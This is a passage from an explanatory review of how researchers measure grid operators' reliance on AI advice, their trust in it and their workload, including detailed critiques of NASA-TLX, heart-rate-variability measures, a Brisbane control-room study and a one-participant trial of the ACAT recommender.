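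Ben and Carl score the same on acceptance and switching, but with the tool Ben went from 14 right decisions to 18, while Carl fell from 14 to 10. Carl ignored the advice whenever it could have helped him and followed it whenever it was wrong. Few real operators would go to that extreme, but one might keep to his own view on problems he finds easy to picture and defer to the tool on problems that both he and the tool handle poorly.

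Anna has the highest acceptance rate, and she improves from 14 to 16 with the tool. But she never refuses its advice, which is dangerous because her performance depends entirely on the tool's. If a change in the grid's layout made the tool wrong half the time, she would be wrong half the time too.

The denominator matters when comparing rates of "over-reliance" across studies. Anna accepted 4 pieces of wrong advice, which is 100% of the wrong advice she received, 40% of the 10 cases in which she and the tool initially disagreed, and 20% of all the recommendations she received. Researchers have used more than one such denominator, so the headline percentages in two papers may differ even if the operators behaved the same way.

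### Fitting the ratios to a power grid

The ratios are designed for problems that have a right answer and advice that the operator either takes or leaves. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used such measures on classification tasks, which meet both conditions. An overloaded line may have half a dozen acceptable remedies, so researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as right, for example any action that removes the overload without causing another violation. They would also have to define following the advice, for example as changing the same power station's output in the same direction.

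Partial acceptance requires a separate measure, the *weight of advice*, which is how far the operator moves towards the tool's recommendation as a fraction of the original gap. Suppose an operator plans to raise output by 40 megawatts, the tool recommends 100, and the operator settles on 70. The operator has moved 30 of the 60 megawatts towards the tool's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that the operator ignored the tool, and 1 would mean full acceptance. This also measures only how much the operator relied on the tool, so researchers still have to work out whether 70 was a better choice than 40.

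Asking operators for a first answer is also awkward, because the extra step may change the result. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided before they saw the advice, but a real operator with 15 minutes to clear a violation does not write down a first choice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, among the methods that improved reliance. Operators who have to commit to an answer first in a study could therefore show better judgement than they would in a control room.

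Researchers can avoid this by having some operators solve the scenarios without the tool, then using their answers to estimate how often the others would have been right on their own. This gives a rougher figure and uses up scarce participants, but it doesn't change the task. When neither method is practical, reporting acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately is still far better than reporting a single acceptance rate.

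### Planting wrong advice

If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, researchers need 80 recommendations on average to see four errors, and few operators have time for that many. Researchers can solve this problem by inserting errors deliberately, provided that the grid is simulated.

A competent operator should be able to catch a seeded error with the information on the screen. Advice to correct low voltage by disconnecting a capacitor would work, because capacitors raise the voltage and disconnecting one would lower it further. An error is not useful if it is so obvious that every operator would reject it, such as advice to switch off half of Seattle, or if it is hidden in data that operators never see, so that none of them could detect it. It also helps if operators can solve the problem unaided, because an operator whose first answer was wrong drops out of the refusal ratio. If only one case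 remains, the ratio can only be 0% or 100%.

Four errors in 20 give a usable ratio, but no utility would install a tool that was wrong that often. Participants who catch an early mistake will probably start looking for others, and would then seem more vigilant than they would be with a tool that fails once a month.

The timing of a planted error matters for the same reason. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments, in which people who received complete recommendations relied on them too much, and increasingly so over time. This happened even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period, so tiredness alone does not explain it. In two other studies, people could often judge the advice well on easy decisions but became much more over-reliant on difficult ones. A researcher who plants one obvious error in the first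 hour is therefore testing operators when they are most alert. An error planted late, on a hard problem and after a long run of good advice, would be a fairer test of the over-reliance that a utility has to worry about.

### How closely trust predicts reliance

The strongest figures on this question concern what people say they would do. In the CSIRO studies, participants rated their trust in an AI system and then how far they agreed with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." Statistical models that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. In the study where the systems differed in fairness, the models explained 30% to 55% without trust as a factor. In a later study, with other factors held constant, a one standard deviation increase in the full checklist's score was associated with an increase of 0.83 standard deviations in intention,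 compared with 0.75 for the three-statement version.

These numbers are impressive, but they make the questionnaire look more predictive than it is. People gave both sets of answers in one sitting, about a system they had only read about, and "I can trust the AI assistant" is close in meaning to "I would follow its recommendation." The team had also chosen the three short statements partly because they correlated well with intention. The team acknowledges that people do not always act as they intend, and calls for studies of actual behaviour.

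Trust may predict behaviour much less well than it predicts intention. Suppose that intention correlates 0.5 with what operators later do, and that trust affects behaviour only through intention. Multiplying the 0.83 link between trust and intention by 0.5 gives about 0.42 for the link between trust and behaviour, which would account for less than a fifth of the differences in operators' behaviour. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower in a control room, where procedures, time pressure and colleagues also affect what operators do.

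Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent experiments that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, though they do not calculate a correlation between the two. The experiments had about 309 participants on average. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise. Certified operators might behave differently. The grid studies cannot settle the question, because the ACAT trial's trust scores came from one person and TenneT's operators never received poor advice that they could have refused.

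Even a perfect correlation between trust and acceptance would not show whether operators accept the right recommendations. Ben and Carl accepted the same number of recommendations, so a questionnaire that predicted acceptance perfectly would give them the same score. A trust score reflects a general opinion of the tool, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each recommendation. An operator who correctly believes a tool is right 80% of the time still has to work out which 20% of its recommendations to reject.

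People can also find it hard to describe how they would use a tool. Zhang and Reicherts interviewed professional pilots, who said they would not trust an AI blindly but also rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation. Both positions are sensible, but they don't show what a pilot would do with a given recommendation. A grid operator's answers on a trust questionnaire have the same limitation.

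### Why keep the questionnaires?

Questionnaires are still useful because action logs don't show why an operator did something. If an operator rejects good advice, the utility needs to know whether he finds the tool unreliable, can't follow its reasoning or resents it. Each reason needs a different remedy, and Madsen and Gregor's separate constructs help distinguish them.

Trust scores may also help predict whether operators will use a tool at all. Participants in a trial have to look at the recommendations, but operators on a normal shift can often leave the window closed. A utility could use a low score to spot that risk before it pays for the installation. Researchers could also use the CSIRO team's short version to follow trust over several months and see how far it falls after a bad recommendation and how long it takes to recover.

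Trust ratings and records of what operators do are most useful together. An operator who reports low trust but accepts nearly all of the tool's advice may feel that management expects it. If an operator reports high trust and misses every seeded error, they need training in where the tool goes wrong. A study could collect both measures with little extra effort by having operators respond to the three short statements after each scenario, before they learn how it turned out, and logging the tool's advice alongside the operator's action.

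## How is workload measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers can ask operators how hard a task was, record what their hearts and eyes do during it, or test how much attention they have to spare. These methods often produce conflicting results for the same hour of work. This is usually because hard work affects how people feel, how their bodies respond and what they get done, and these effects don't rise and fall together.

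### How NASA-TLX produces a score

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart issued a paper version in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (1986), after more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988), the chapter that set out the theory, defines workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. A new operator and an experienced one can therefore have different workloads when they handle the same overloaded line.

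After a task, the operator marks six scales from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a high mark always means a heavier load. In the original method the operator also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it. Here is an invented example:

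| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How far they fell short | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | Bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
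| Total | | 300 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 divided by 15, or 64.7. The unweighted score, known as Raw TLX, is the average of the ratings, which is 300 divided by 6, or 50. A colleague who gave identical ratings but cared most about performance and frustration could have a weighted score of 50.7.

Many researchers skip the weights because the plain average, known as Raw TLX, is quicker. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. Some found Raw TLX more sensitive to changes in the task, some less and some equally so, and she concluded that "you can take your pick". *Weight watchers* points out that the pairwise comparisons used to set the weights give people no direct way to call two scales equally important. Anyone who answers consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their top scale always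 supplies a third of the total weight and their bottom scale none.

A plain average has a different weakness because it can hide high ratings on some scales when the rest are low. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), which is not about power grids, prints every participant's ratings. One of its 18 participants rated mental demand 20 out of 21 and effort 21, but nothing else above 5. The average was 8.2, which looks like a fairly easy task. An operator's average can look low in the same way because desk work involves little physical demand.

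### Why scores from different versions don't match

Grid researchers have also used shorter scales, including one from 0 to 5 and one with ten points. Rescaling the answers to 100 doesn't make them comparable.

Workload scores can differ because scales start at different numbers. If a ten-point scale starts at 1, an operator who found the task effortless scores 1, which becomes 10 out of 100 when multiplied by ten. On the 0-to-5 scale, the same operator scores 0. The correct conversion for a 1-to-10 scale is to subtract 1, divide by 9 and multiply by 100, which turns a 6 into about 56. The fairness study gives its range as 0 to 21, but none of the 108 ratings is below 1, so the form may have started at 1. The group's average of 7 converts to 33 out of 100 if the scale started at 0, and 30 if it started at 1.

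Rounding causes more trouble because each step on the 0-to-5 scale covers 20 points of the original. An operator who would have marked 52 for one tool and 68 for another has to choose 3 for both, so the 16-point difference disappears. Marks of 49 and 51 become 2 and 3, which turns a 2-point difference into one of 20 points. In a large sample these errors partly cancel out, but in a study of three people they may not.

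People may also answer differently when a scale looks different. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that researchers have no common standard for the scale's appearance or for rounding, and that this inconsistency may bias results. Taylor's University of Virginia thesis, *Tipping the Scales*, also examined reversal. Reversal matters for the performance scale, where low marks mean good performance and an operator in a hurry might mark 70 to mean "I did well". In the example above, that slip would raise the plain average from 50 to 56.7.

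A utility can compare two tools if the same operators rate both on the same form. If one tool scored 2 out of 5 in one study and another scored 5 out of 10 in a different study, the utility should not conclude from those scores that the first tool is less demanding.

### Does the total mean anything?

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, go further and challenge the index's arithmetic. They criticize it on the basis of levels of measurement, meaning what kind of information a number carries. Averaging makes sense if equal steps on a scale stand for equal amounts, as they do with kilograms. But if a rating of 80 only means "more than 60" by an unknown amount, an average can mislead.

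Suppose an operator rates task A at 50 for both mental demand and frustration, and task B at 20 and 90. B seems harder because its average is 55, compared with 50 for A. If the operator had used the scale slightly differently and rated B at 10 and 80, the ratings would still be in the same order, but B's average would be 45 and A would seem harder. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of numbers, we can't tell from the averages which task imposed more workload.

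The usual defence of the TLX is practical. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, which predates this criticism, treats workload as an operational concept, defined largely by how it is measured, and justifies the measure by its usefulness. On this view, a TLX score is more like an examination mark than a weight in kilograms. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) cites several independent evaluations that support the questionnaire's reliability and sensitivity, and reports that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. Popularity isn't evidence of validity, though. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original publication reported a test of validity, but no test of reliability or of whether the six scales belong together.

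Workload ratings are useful in practice for comparing similar tasks. Hart and Staveland found that people disagreed widely about the absolute level of a task's workload but ranked tasks quite consistently. They also accepted that workload has no physical unit or clear zero, and that comparisons across different types of task are not generally meaningful. A single score of 35 from a trial with no baseline is therefore weak evidence that a tool is easy to use. Reporting the six ratings as well as the total is safer, because a change in time pressure or frustration at least gives a designer something specific to investigate.

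### What the heart can show

Heart rate variability (HRV) depends partly on two sets of nerves. Parasympathetic nerves slow the heart and can change its rhythm from one beat to the next, while sympathetic nerves speed it up over several seconds. During mental effort, the parasympathetic influence tends to weaken and the gaps between beats tend to become more even.

For example, five gaps between heartbeats might last 800, 850, 790, 840 and 820 milliseconds. Real recordings need many more beats, but five gaps are enough to show the calculations.

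- *SDNN* is the standard deviation of the gaps, or how widely they spread around their average of 820. Here it is 25 milliseconds. Both sets of nerves influence it.
- *RMSSD* uses the change from each gap to the next: +50, −60, +50 and −20. Square these, average the squares and take the square root, which gives 47 milliseconds. It mainly reflects the parasympathetic nerves, because only they act that quickly.

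If the same five gaps had come in rising order, from 790 to 850, SDNN would still be 25 but RMSSD would fall to 16. A slow drift in heart rate can therefore raise SDNN while leaving RMSSD small.

The third common measure, the *LF/HF ratio*, takes more processing. Software converts the gaps between heartbeats into a curve over time, then divides the strength of the curve's low-frequency waves (0.04 to 0.15 cycles a second) by that of its high-frequency waves (0.15 to 0.4). Researchers have often read a high ratio as a sign that the sympathetic nerves are dominant and the person is under strain.

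Many physiologists reject that reading, because both sets of nerves contribute to the low-frequency waves. The ratio can also double simply because the high-frequency part has halved. Breathing is a bigger problem in a control room. The heart speeds up and slows down with each breath, so someone who takes 15 breaths a minute produces waves at 0.25 cycles a second, in the high band. At six breaths a minute, the same waves move to 0.1 cycles a second, in the low band, and the ratio rises even if the person is calm. An operator talking on the phone breathes irregularly and often slowly. The ratio may still be a useful sign of change when researchers control breathing and posture, but operators at work have to talk and move.

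Speech and movement disturb the other measures too, as do caffeine, tiredness and anxiety about taking part. A single recording error can ruin a short sample. If the equipment misses one beat in the example and merges the gaps of 790 and 840 into one of 1,630, RMSSD jumps from 47 to about 650. Researchers have to find and remove such errors, either with software or by eye.

Recording length also limits the choice of measure. The slowest waves in the low-frequency band last 25 seconds, so a one-minute recording captures only about two of them. RMSSD is the most suitable measure for short recordings, and researchers have used it on samples of only ten seconds. Because resting values differ greatly between people, an operator's reading is most informative when compared with the same person's baseline, preferably from the same day.

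### Eyes and spare attention

Pupils widen when people think hard, typically by less than half a millimetre, but they can change by several millimetres in response to light. When an operator looks from a dark network diagram to a white document, their pupils may shrink considerably for reasons unrelated to workload. Researchers can limit the problem with constant lighting and screens of similar brightness, which is possible in a laboratory but difficult in a control room with a wall display and a night shift.

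Eye-tracking glasses also record where someone looks. A *fixation* is a pause on one spot, a *saccade* is the jump to the next, and *dwell time* is the total time spent on an area. These are good measures of attention but ambiguous measures of workload, because a long fixation can mean that an operator is concentrating, interested or confused.

The pilot study at Texas A&M shows how gaze data can help identify problems in a display. Gooris and colleagues had their three participants think aloud while running the tornado simulation, then repeat it in a second session with an eye tracker. When participants changed a generator's output, they looked at the box for the requested power about 38 times, for 16.8 seconds in all. They looked at the generator's limits about 12 times, for 3.6 seconds. They often asked for more power than the generator could produce, and no extra power came. The researchers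 suggested making the limits more prominent or adding a warning.

That is a useful design finding, and the eye tracker helped locate the fault. But the study was designed to measure situation awareness and did not score workload. The clearest signs of strain were participants' comments that they felt short of time and paused to collect their thoughts. Talking through every action may have added to their workload.

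A *secondary task* measures workload by testing how much attention the main task leaves free. The operator runs the grid while pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the response takes 0.4 seconds with nothing else to do and 0.9 seconds during an overload, the overload is probably using attention that was free before. A spoken secondary task competes with phone calls more than with reading a diagram, so it could make a phone-heavy emergency seem more demanding than one handled on screen. Some people also concentrate on the button and neglect the grid, which would be unacceptable in a live control room. Researchers there could instead time something operators already do, such as acknowledging routine alarms.

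### Three operators in Brisbane

*Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) is the best record of how these measures behave with working grid operators. It covers three operators at the Australian Energy Market Operator's control room in Brisbane, which helps run an interconnected grid of about 40,000 kilometres. One had less than a year's experience, one had 15 years and one had nearly 30. The first two took part in two days of emergency training. The least and most experienced operators then wore the measuring equipment on two days of live work, during shift handovers and quiet afternoons.

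The researchers recorded heart activity through electrodes on both wrists and used RMSSD as the measure. For ratings, they used the Workload Profile instead of NASA-TLX because its eight scales include listening and speaking. Operators rate each scale from 0 to 100, and the score is the average. In training, operators rated each phase of an exercise separately, so their ratings can be compared with the heart data as events unfold. A lower RMSSD in this table should mean more strain.

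| Operator and change of phase | Workload rating | Cardiac figure | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer: reconfiguring the grid near a bushfire, then checking it is secure | 45 → 10 | 0.69 → 0.65 | No |
| Newcomer: the first line then fails | 10 → 90 | 0.65 → 0.65 | No |
| 15-year operator: start of the bushfire exercise to the first line failure | 31 → 100 | 0.79 → 0.80 | No |
| 15-year operator: normal work, then a cyberattack | 59 → 81 | 0.79 → 0.815 | No |
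| 15-year operator: normal work, then an urgent line outage | 28 → 55 | 0.80 → 0.78 | Yes |

The newcomer seems to have mostly watched while others checked the grid, which would explain a low rating. The growing tension in the room could explain the change in heart activity. The 15-year operator had probably dealt with bushfires before and could be extremely busy without being alarmed. These explanations are reasonable, but with only one person in each role, nobody can separate the effect of experience from the effect of the job.

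The cardiac figures are also puzzling because Afzal and colleagues give them without a unit. RMSSD in a resting adult is usually a few hundredths of a second, so a value of 0.80 is far too large in seconds and far too small in milliseconds. However, 0.80 seconds would be a normal average time between heartbeats, equivalent to 75 beats a minute. The researchers may have rescaled their results, or the figures may show heart rate instead of heart rate variability (HRV). Heart rate also responds to stress, but if that is what the figures show, they shouldn't be cited as evidence about HRV. Electrodes rubbing on the desk also added noise, and the newcomer's heart data from the cyberattack exercise were unusable.

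Afzal and colleagues conclude that unexpected events raised cognitive load. The ratings support this within some exercises but not across the whole study. The newcomer gave a rating of 80 to two uneventful afternoons of live work, but only 39 to the last phase of an exercise in which two states' networks separated. Real responsibility may have made the quiet afternoons feel harder, or the newcomer may have used the scale differently in the two settings.

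The gaze data were more informative. On quiet afternoons, the 30-year veteran spent about half the time looking at one of seven screens. In the exercises, the 15-year operator repeatedly looked back and forth between a written procedure on one screen and the controls on others. Operators had to find each procedure by hand among hundreds of documents. A workload score could have shown that the exercise was hard, but the eye tracker and the observers helped explain the difficulty.

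### A larger test with engineering students

Researchers have found it easier to recruit people for simulated chemical-plant control rooms. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and the others included doctoral students and some professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, they dealt with three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes each. The researchers recommend using real operators in future studies.

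In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared two groups from this experiment. Both had procedures on screen, and one also had an AI system that suggested what to do. The paper reports a total of 47 people, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

| Measure | Group with AI suggestions |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Lower workload |
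| Pulse and pupil size | Lower, consistent with less strain |
| Skin conductance, which rises with sweating | Higher, consistent with more arousal |
| Reaction and recovery time | Faster |
| Final state of the plant | About the same |
| Situation awareness | Lower |

A reader would conclude from the questionnaire alone that the AI made the job easier, but might conclude the opposite from the skin data alone. The fall in situation awareness matters most for safety, and it contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the system increased awareness. Abbas and colleagues compare group averages on a chart without margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

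Even the formula for the TLX score is uncertain. Abbas and colleagues describe the score as the average of the six ratings, but Amazu and colleagues print a formula that takes the square root of that average. With the square root, averages of 25 and 100 become 5 and 10, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. The square root may be a printing error, but readers need to know which formula the researchers used to tell how large the difference in workload was.

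A companion paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), reports that participants accepted the smartwatches easily and found the questionnaires after each fault a welcome break. Some objected to questions during a fault, when they were short of time or facing many alarms. The researchers also warn that getting a useful measure of heart-rate variability takes a lot of data processing.

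### Why sound measures can diverge

Workload ratings, heart rate variability and logged performance can disagree even when all three are accurate. For example, an operator might have to clear one overload, then three at once. She works much harder and clears all three in time. Her rating rises from 30 to 75 and her heart rate variability falls, but her logged performance stays perfect. When a fourth overload appears, she stops answering a neighbouring control room's calls so that she can keep up. Her performance is now worse, but her rating may hardly change because she has dropped part of the job.

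Hart and Staveland define workload roughly as the effort an operator needs to reach a given level of performance. Under this definition, an operator can keep performance steady by working harder, or keep effort steady by letting performance slip. A tool that leaves performance unchanged may still be worth having if operators achieve the same result with less effort.

The measures also cover different periods. A heart recording covers the whole task, while a rating relies on what the operator remembers at the end. Hart and Staveland note that each moment's experience is quickly replaced by the next, so a calm ending could make the operator remember a frantic start as less demanding. Hart adds that the previous task can influence a rating. The same overload may seem easy after a simulated blackout and hard after an idle hour.

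A task can also be demanding without being busy. Hart cites research in which people found long periods of watching for rare signals very demanding, largely because they were bored. An operator on a quiet night might report a high workload even though the log records almost no activity.

A conflict between measures is therefore a reason to look at what the operator was doing at the time. HRV and the questionnaire also conflicted in the 2022 ACAT trial, and with one participant the cause is especially hard to identify. Averaging the measures into one "workload index" discards the information that could explain the difference.

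### Quiet shifts and emergencies

A low average workload is poor evidence that operators will cope in an emergency, because emergencies take up so little of their time. The Brisbane operators work 12-hour shifts. Suppose workload is 20 for a whole shift except during a 15-minute emergency, when it rises to 80. The average is 21. If a new tool cuts routine workload to 15 but raises emergency workload to 95 by giving operators more to read, the average falls to 17. The tool looks like an improvement even though it makes emergencies harder to handle.

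TenneT's workload score of zero for GridOptions needs the same caution, since the tool is for planning ahead and not for emergencies.

In the Brisbane study, the operator with 15 years' experience rated workload at 100 throughout the second half of the bushfire exercise and wrote that it was impossible to do all the required tasks. A single rating at the end of the two training days might have hidden this. Rating each phase separately takes little extra time and lets researchers report the highest score as well as the average.

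Even a rating taken during an emergency doesn't show how close an operator is to missing something. Hart says that researchers are still far from agreeing on a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. In a simulator, they could look for the limit by adding faults one at a time until the operator starts to miss alarms or leave violations uncleared. If operators can handle four faults with the tool and only three without it, the tool has raised their limit in a simulated emergency, which an average workload score would not show.

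## What did the one-participant trial of a machine-learning recommender find?

The only participant in the ACAT trial ignored much of the tool's advice, trusted it less than a printed manual, and did about as well without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool had faults, but that he distrusted it even though it sometimes helped him. His distrust seems mostly reasonable, given their data.

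### The tool and the test grid

ACAT stands for AI-Based Contingency Action Tool. Its developers at PNNL simulated many patterns of supply and demand on one grid, ran contingency analysis on each, and trained a neural network on the violations. When a new violation appears, a separate algorithm compares the grid with known stable states and works out the steps needed to reach one. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause further violations, and ACAT displays the steps as text on a large monitor. At the time of the trial, it could handle only line and transformer failures on a grid with a fixed layout. The researchers rated it 3 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness.

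They tested it on the IEEE 118-bus model, a simplified grid that engineers derived in 1962 from part of a real American grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The model has no operating rules, so *A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2022) supplies some. It divides the grid into three areas, sets limits and gives emergency procedures. The participant had a printed copy of the manual in every trial, with or without ACAT.

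Anderson and colleagues describe the people in the study as former operations engineering staff of Peak RC, once the reliability coordinator for most of the western grid. Operations engineers usually carry out studies for the operators at the desk, so the participant had probably worked close to certified operators without being one himself.

### Three sessions in September 2021

In the first of the three part-day sessions, the participant learned the layout of the grid and practised with the simulator and ACAT. Training included restoring the whole grid after a simulated blackout.

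He then worked alone through seven scenarios, acting as reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator at once. He had two consoles, one with a "study mode" where he could test a solution without affecting anything, and one representing the live grid, where he carried out his decision. Each trial lasted about ten minutes, and he never saw the same scenario twice in one day.

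The researchers measured heart rate variability (HRV), logged the participant's actions, interviewed him, and had him complete the NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire. When he had worked without ACAT, the trust questionnaire covered the written procedures instead.

The researchers did not report how many of ACAT's recommendations the participant followed, only that he avoided using the tool in many of the scenarios where it was available. "With ACAT" therefore means that he could see its advice, whether or not he used it.

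### What happened in each scenario

The table gives times in seconds and penalties from the live console. The action penalty measures how much the participant changed the grid, and the system penalty measures the violations he left. Lower penalties are better. E means easy, M medium and H hard.

| Scenario | Condition he met first | Time without → with ACAT | Action penalty without → with | System penalty without → with |
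|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: high voltage in the north | Without | 591 → 0 | 2.3 → 1.2 | 112.7 → 8.4 |
| E2: high voltage in the west | Not stated | 462 → 103 | 77 → 296 | 0 → 0 |
| E3: overloaded lines between regions | With | 417 → 630 | 568 → 491 | 0 → 0 |
| M4: overload after losing a transformer | Without | 468 → 918 | 369 → 182 | 0 → 0 |
| M5: risk of voltage collapse | With | 605 → 721 | 448 → 592 | 0 → 0 |
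| M6: voltage collapse in the west | With | 289 → 148 | 203 → 370 | 45.6 → 79.0 |
| H7: possible blackout | With | 560 → 746 | 565 → 876 | 0.9 → 0 |

The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. His action penalty also rose in four and fell in three. Wenskovitch and colleagues say he was generally slower with the tool, but his average time supports this only if E1 is excluded. He solved E1 from memory in the ACAT condition, and the table lists his time as zero. Across all seven pairs, he averaged 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it. Excluding E1, he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it.

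He also repeated E1, E2 and M4 without ACAT. These reruns took only 150 to 194 seconds, so including them makes work without the tool look even faster.

### How much was practice?

The participant had never seen the grid, the tool or the manual before. Wenskovitch and colleagues assumed that his performance would settle after a day's training, but his times kept falling during the trials. He attributed his fast times in later trials to knowing the grid better.

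The order of the trials therefore matters a great deal. The researchers say that trials with and without ACAT alternated, but their accounts of individual scenarios suggest that he had ACAT in the first three, which were M5, H7 and E3 in that order. He repeated M5 and E3 without it the next day, and probably H7 as well. He was faster without ACAT in all three, as one would expect from practice alone.

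Practice also explains the apparent success in E1. The system penalty had already fallen from 112.7 to 8.4 in the rerun without ACAT. The participant remembered that solution and used it again when the tool was available, so the penalty was again 8.4. ACAT did not cause the improvement, and the time of zero seconds does not measure how long its advice takes to use.

The rerun of E2 shows that ACAT did not cause the participant's worse score. His action penalty rose from 77 in the first trial without ACAT to 296 with it, but he scored exactly the same as that second result when he repeated E2 without ACAT, so he had probably used the same solution both times.

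E3 gave the most favourable result for ACAT. The participant had a lower action penalty on his first attempt, with the tool, than on his second, without it. The difference was 13% on the live console and 30% in study mode. Practice and greater familiarity with the grid should have favoured the second attempt, so the tool may have helped. However, he took three and a half minutes longer with the tool and made more checks.

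### A fast answer that left a violation

M6 was the only scenario in which the participant used ACAT first and was still faster with it. He took 148 seconds with the tool and 289 without it, but his solution with the tool was worse.

In study mode, the participant found a solution that removed every violation. On the live console, he left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers local voltage), because he was confident that a single action would be enough. The system penalty rose from zero to 79.0, compared with 45.6 when he worked without ACAT.

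The manual probably contained the missing step. According to Anderson and colleagues, the western area has only one reactor, and switching it out is one remedy for the problem that losing this transformer can cause. They published the manual a year after the trial, so his copy may have differed. He also had the least faith in the procedures in M6, rating it 2 out of 5 compared with an average of 3 in the other scenarios. The researchers could not find out why.

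The participant rated his own performance 5 out of 5 after every scenario, including this one. Without the log, the researchers would have known that the trial was fast and the participant was satisfied, but not that the grid was still outside its limits.

### M4: better solution, twice the time

M4 begins with a failed transformer, overloaded lines and low voltage in some distant places. To fix these problems, the participant had to change the output of several generators without overloading anything else. He solved M4 first without ACAT and later with it.

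With ACAT, the participant cut his action penalty from 369 to 182, and neither solution left any violations. But he took 918 seconds instead of 468, so he would have missed the 15-minute deadline for the most serious predicted violations by 18 seconds.

He spent some of the extra time checking ACAT's advice, as a utility would want an operator to do with an unfamiliar tool. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT "objectively helped" him. It may have, but he was also seeing the scenario for the second time. His penalty was 369 at first, 182 with ACAT, and 285 in the rerun without it. If the rerun came last, as the researchers' account implies, practice could explain nearly half of the improvement, and some of that practice would have included seeing ACAT's solution.

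The two workload measures gave opposite results. All the HRV measures suggested slightly less strain with ACAT, but the participant rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher on the NASA-TLX. At least two explanations are plausible. He may have been calmer because he recognised the problem, but found checking the advice tedious. Or each minute may have been slightly easier while the whole task was harder, because it lasted twice as long. An HRV average does not rise with the length of a task, but a person rating 15 minutes of work afterwards may well take its length into account.

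M4 was unusual. In M5, H7 and E2, the HRV measures suggested more strain with ACAT, while E3 gave mixed results and M6 showed more strain on only some measures. ACAT made little difference to his questionnaire ratings in most scenarios. His average ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were all between 1.29 and 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 5. With ratings so low and only six possible answers, the questionnaire could easily have missed a small difference.

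The researchers also contradict themselves about H7. In their overall results, they say that HRV showed a higher workload with ACAT, and they place the two trials in different groups. But in their discussion of the scenario, they call the HRV data similar. A reader could therefore cite the paper as evidence either that ACAT increased workload in an emergency or that it did not.

### Did he trust ACAT too little?

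The participant rated his agreement with favourable statements from 1 to 5. In five scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.73 and 2.29, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. Since 3 is the midpoint, he was roughly neutral about the procedures and negative about ACAT. Both were new to him when the trial began.

He was less negative at first. After M5, the first trial, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the procedures. These ratings fell quickly in the next trial and then settled. His faith in the tool and attachment to it began very low and rose a little. If he had decided in advance to dislike the tool, he would probably have rated its competence low from the start.

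Wenskovitch and colleagues describe what followed as disuse, the rejection of sound advice. They point to M4 and E3, where the participant had lower action penalties with ACAT but still didn't trust it. If they are right, better training or a better display might have led him to accept useful help.

But they also report good reasons for his distrust. ACAT recommended load shedding too often and increasing generation too rarely. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations, both of which are common remedies. The participant shed no load in any scenario. In M5, for example, he removed every violation without shedding load, whether or not he was using ACAT. A real operator who followed advice to shed load there would have cut off customers unnecessarily.

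Some of the tool's advice may have been within the rules. The manual forbids operators to shed load when the predicted voltage is between 90% and 92% of its normal value, but allows it below 90% if the voltage could collapse. M5 and M6 both involved a risk of collapse, so load shedding might have been allowed in either, though cheaper remedies were available.

The claim that he resolved every scenario also needs qualifying, because the live grid still had a system penalty at the end of every trial in E1 and M6. These penalties don't make the case for load shedding much stronger. Voltage was too high in E1, and cutting demand tends to raise it further. In M6, he had already found a complete solution in study mode but failed to carry it out.

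The comparison with ACAT alone also supports his judgement. Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that in 83% of scenarios, a person with the recommender had a lower penalty for continuous actions, such as changes in generator output, than the tool alone. People who improve on a tool's solution that often are right not to accept it unchanged. However, the figure covers only one kind of penalty, and a person can also get a low action penalty by doing too little, as M6 shows.

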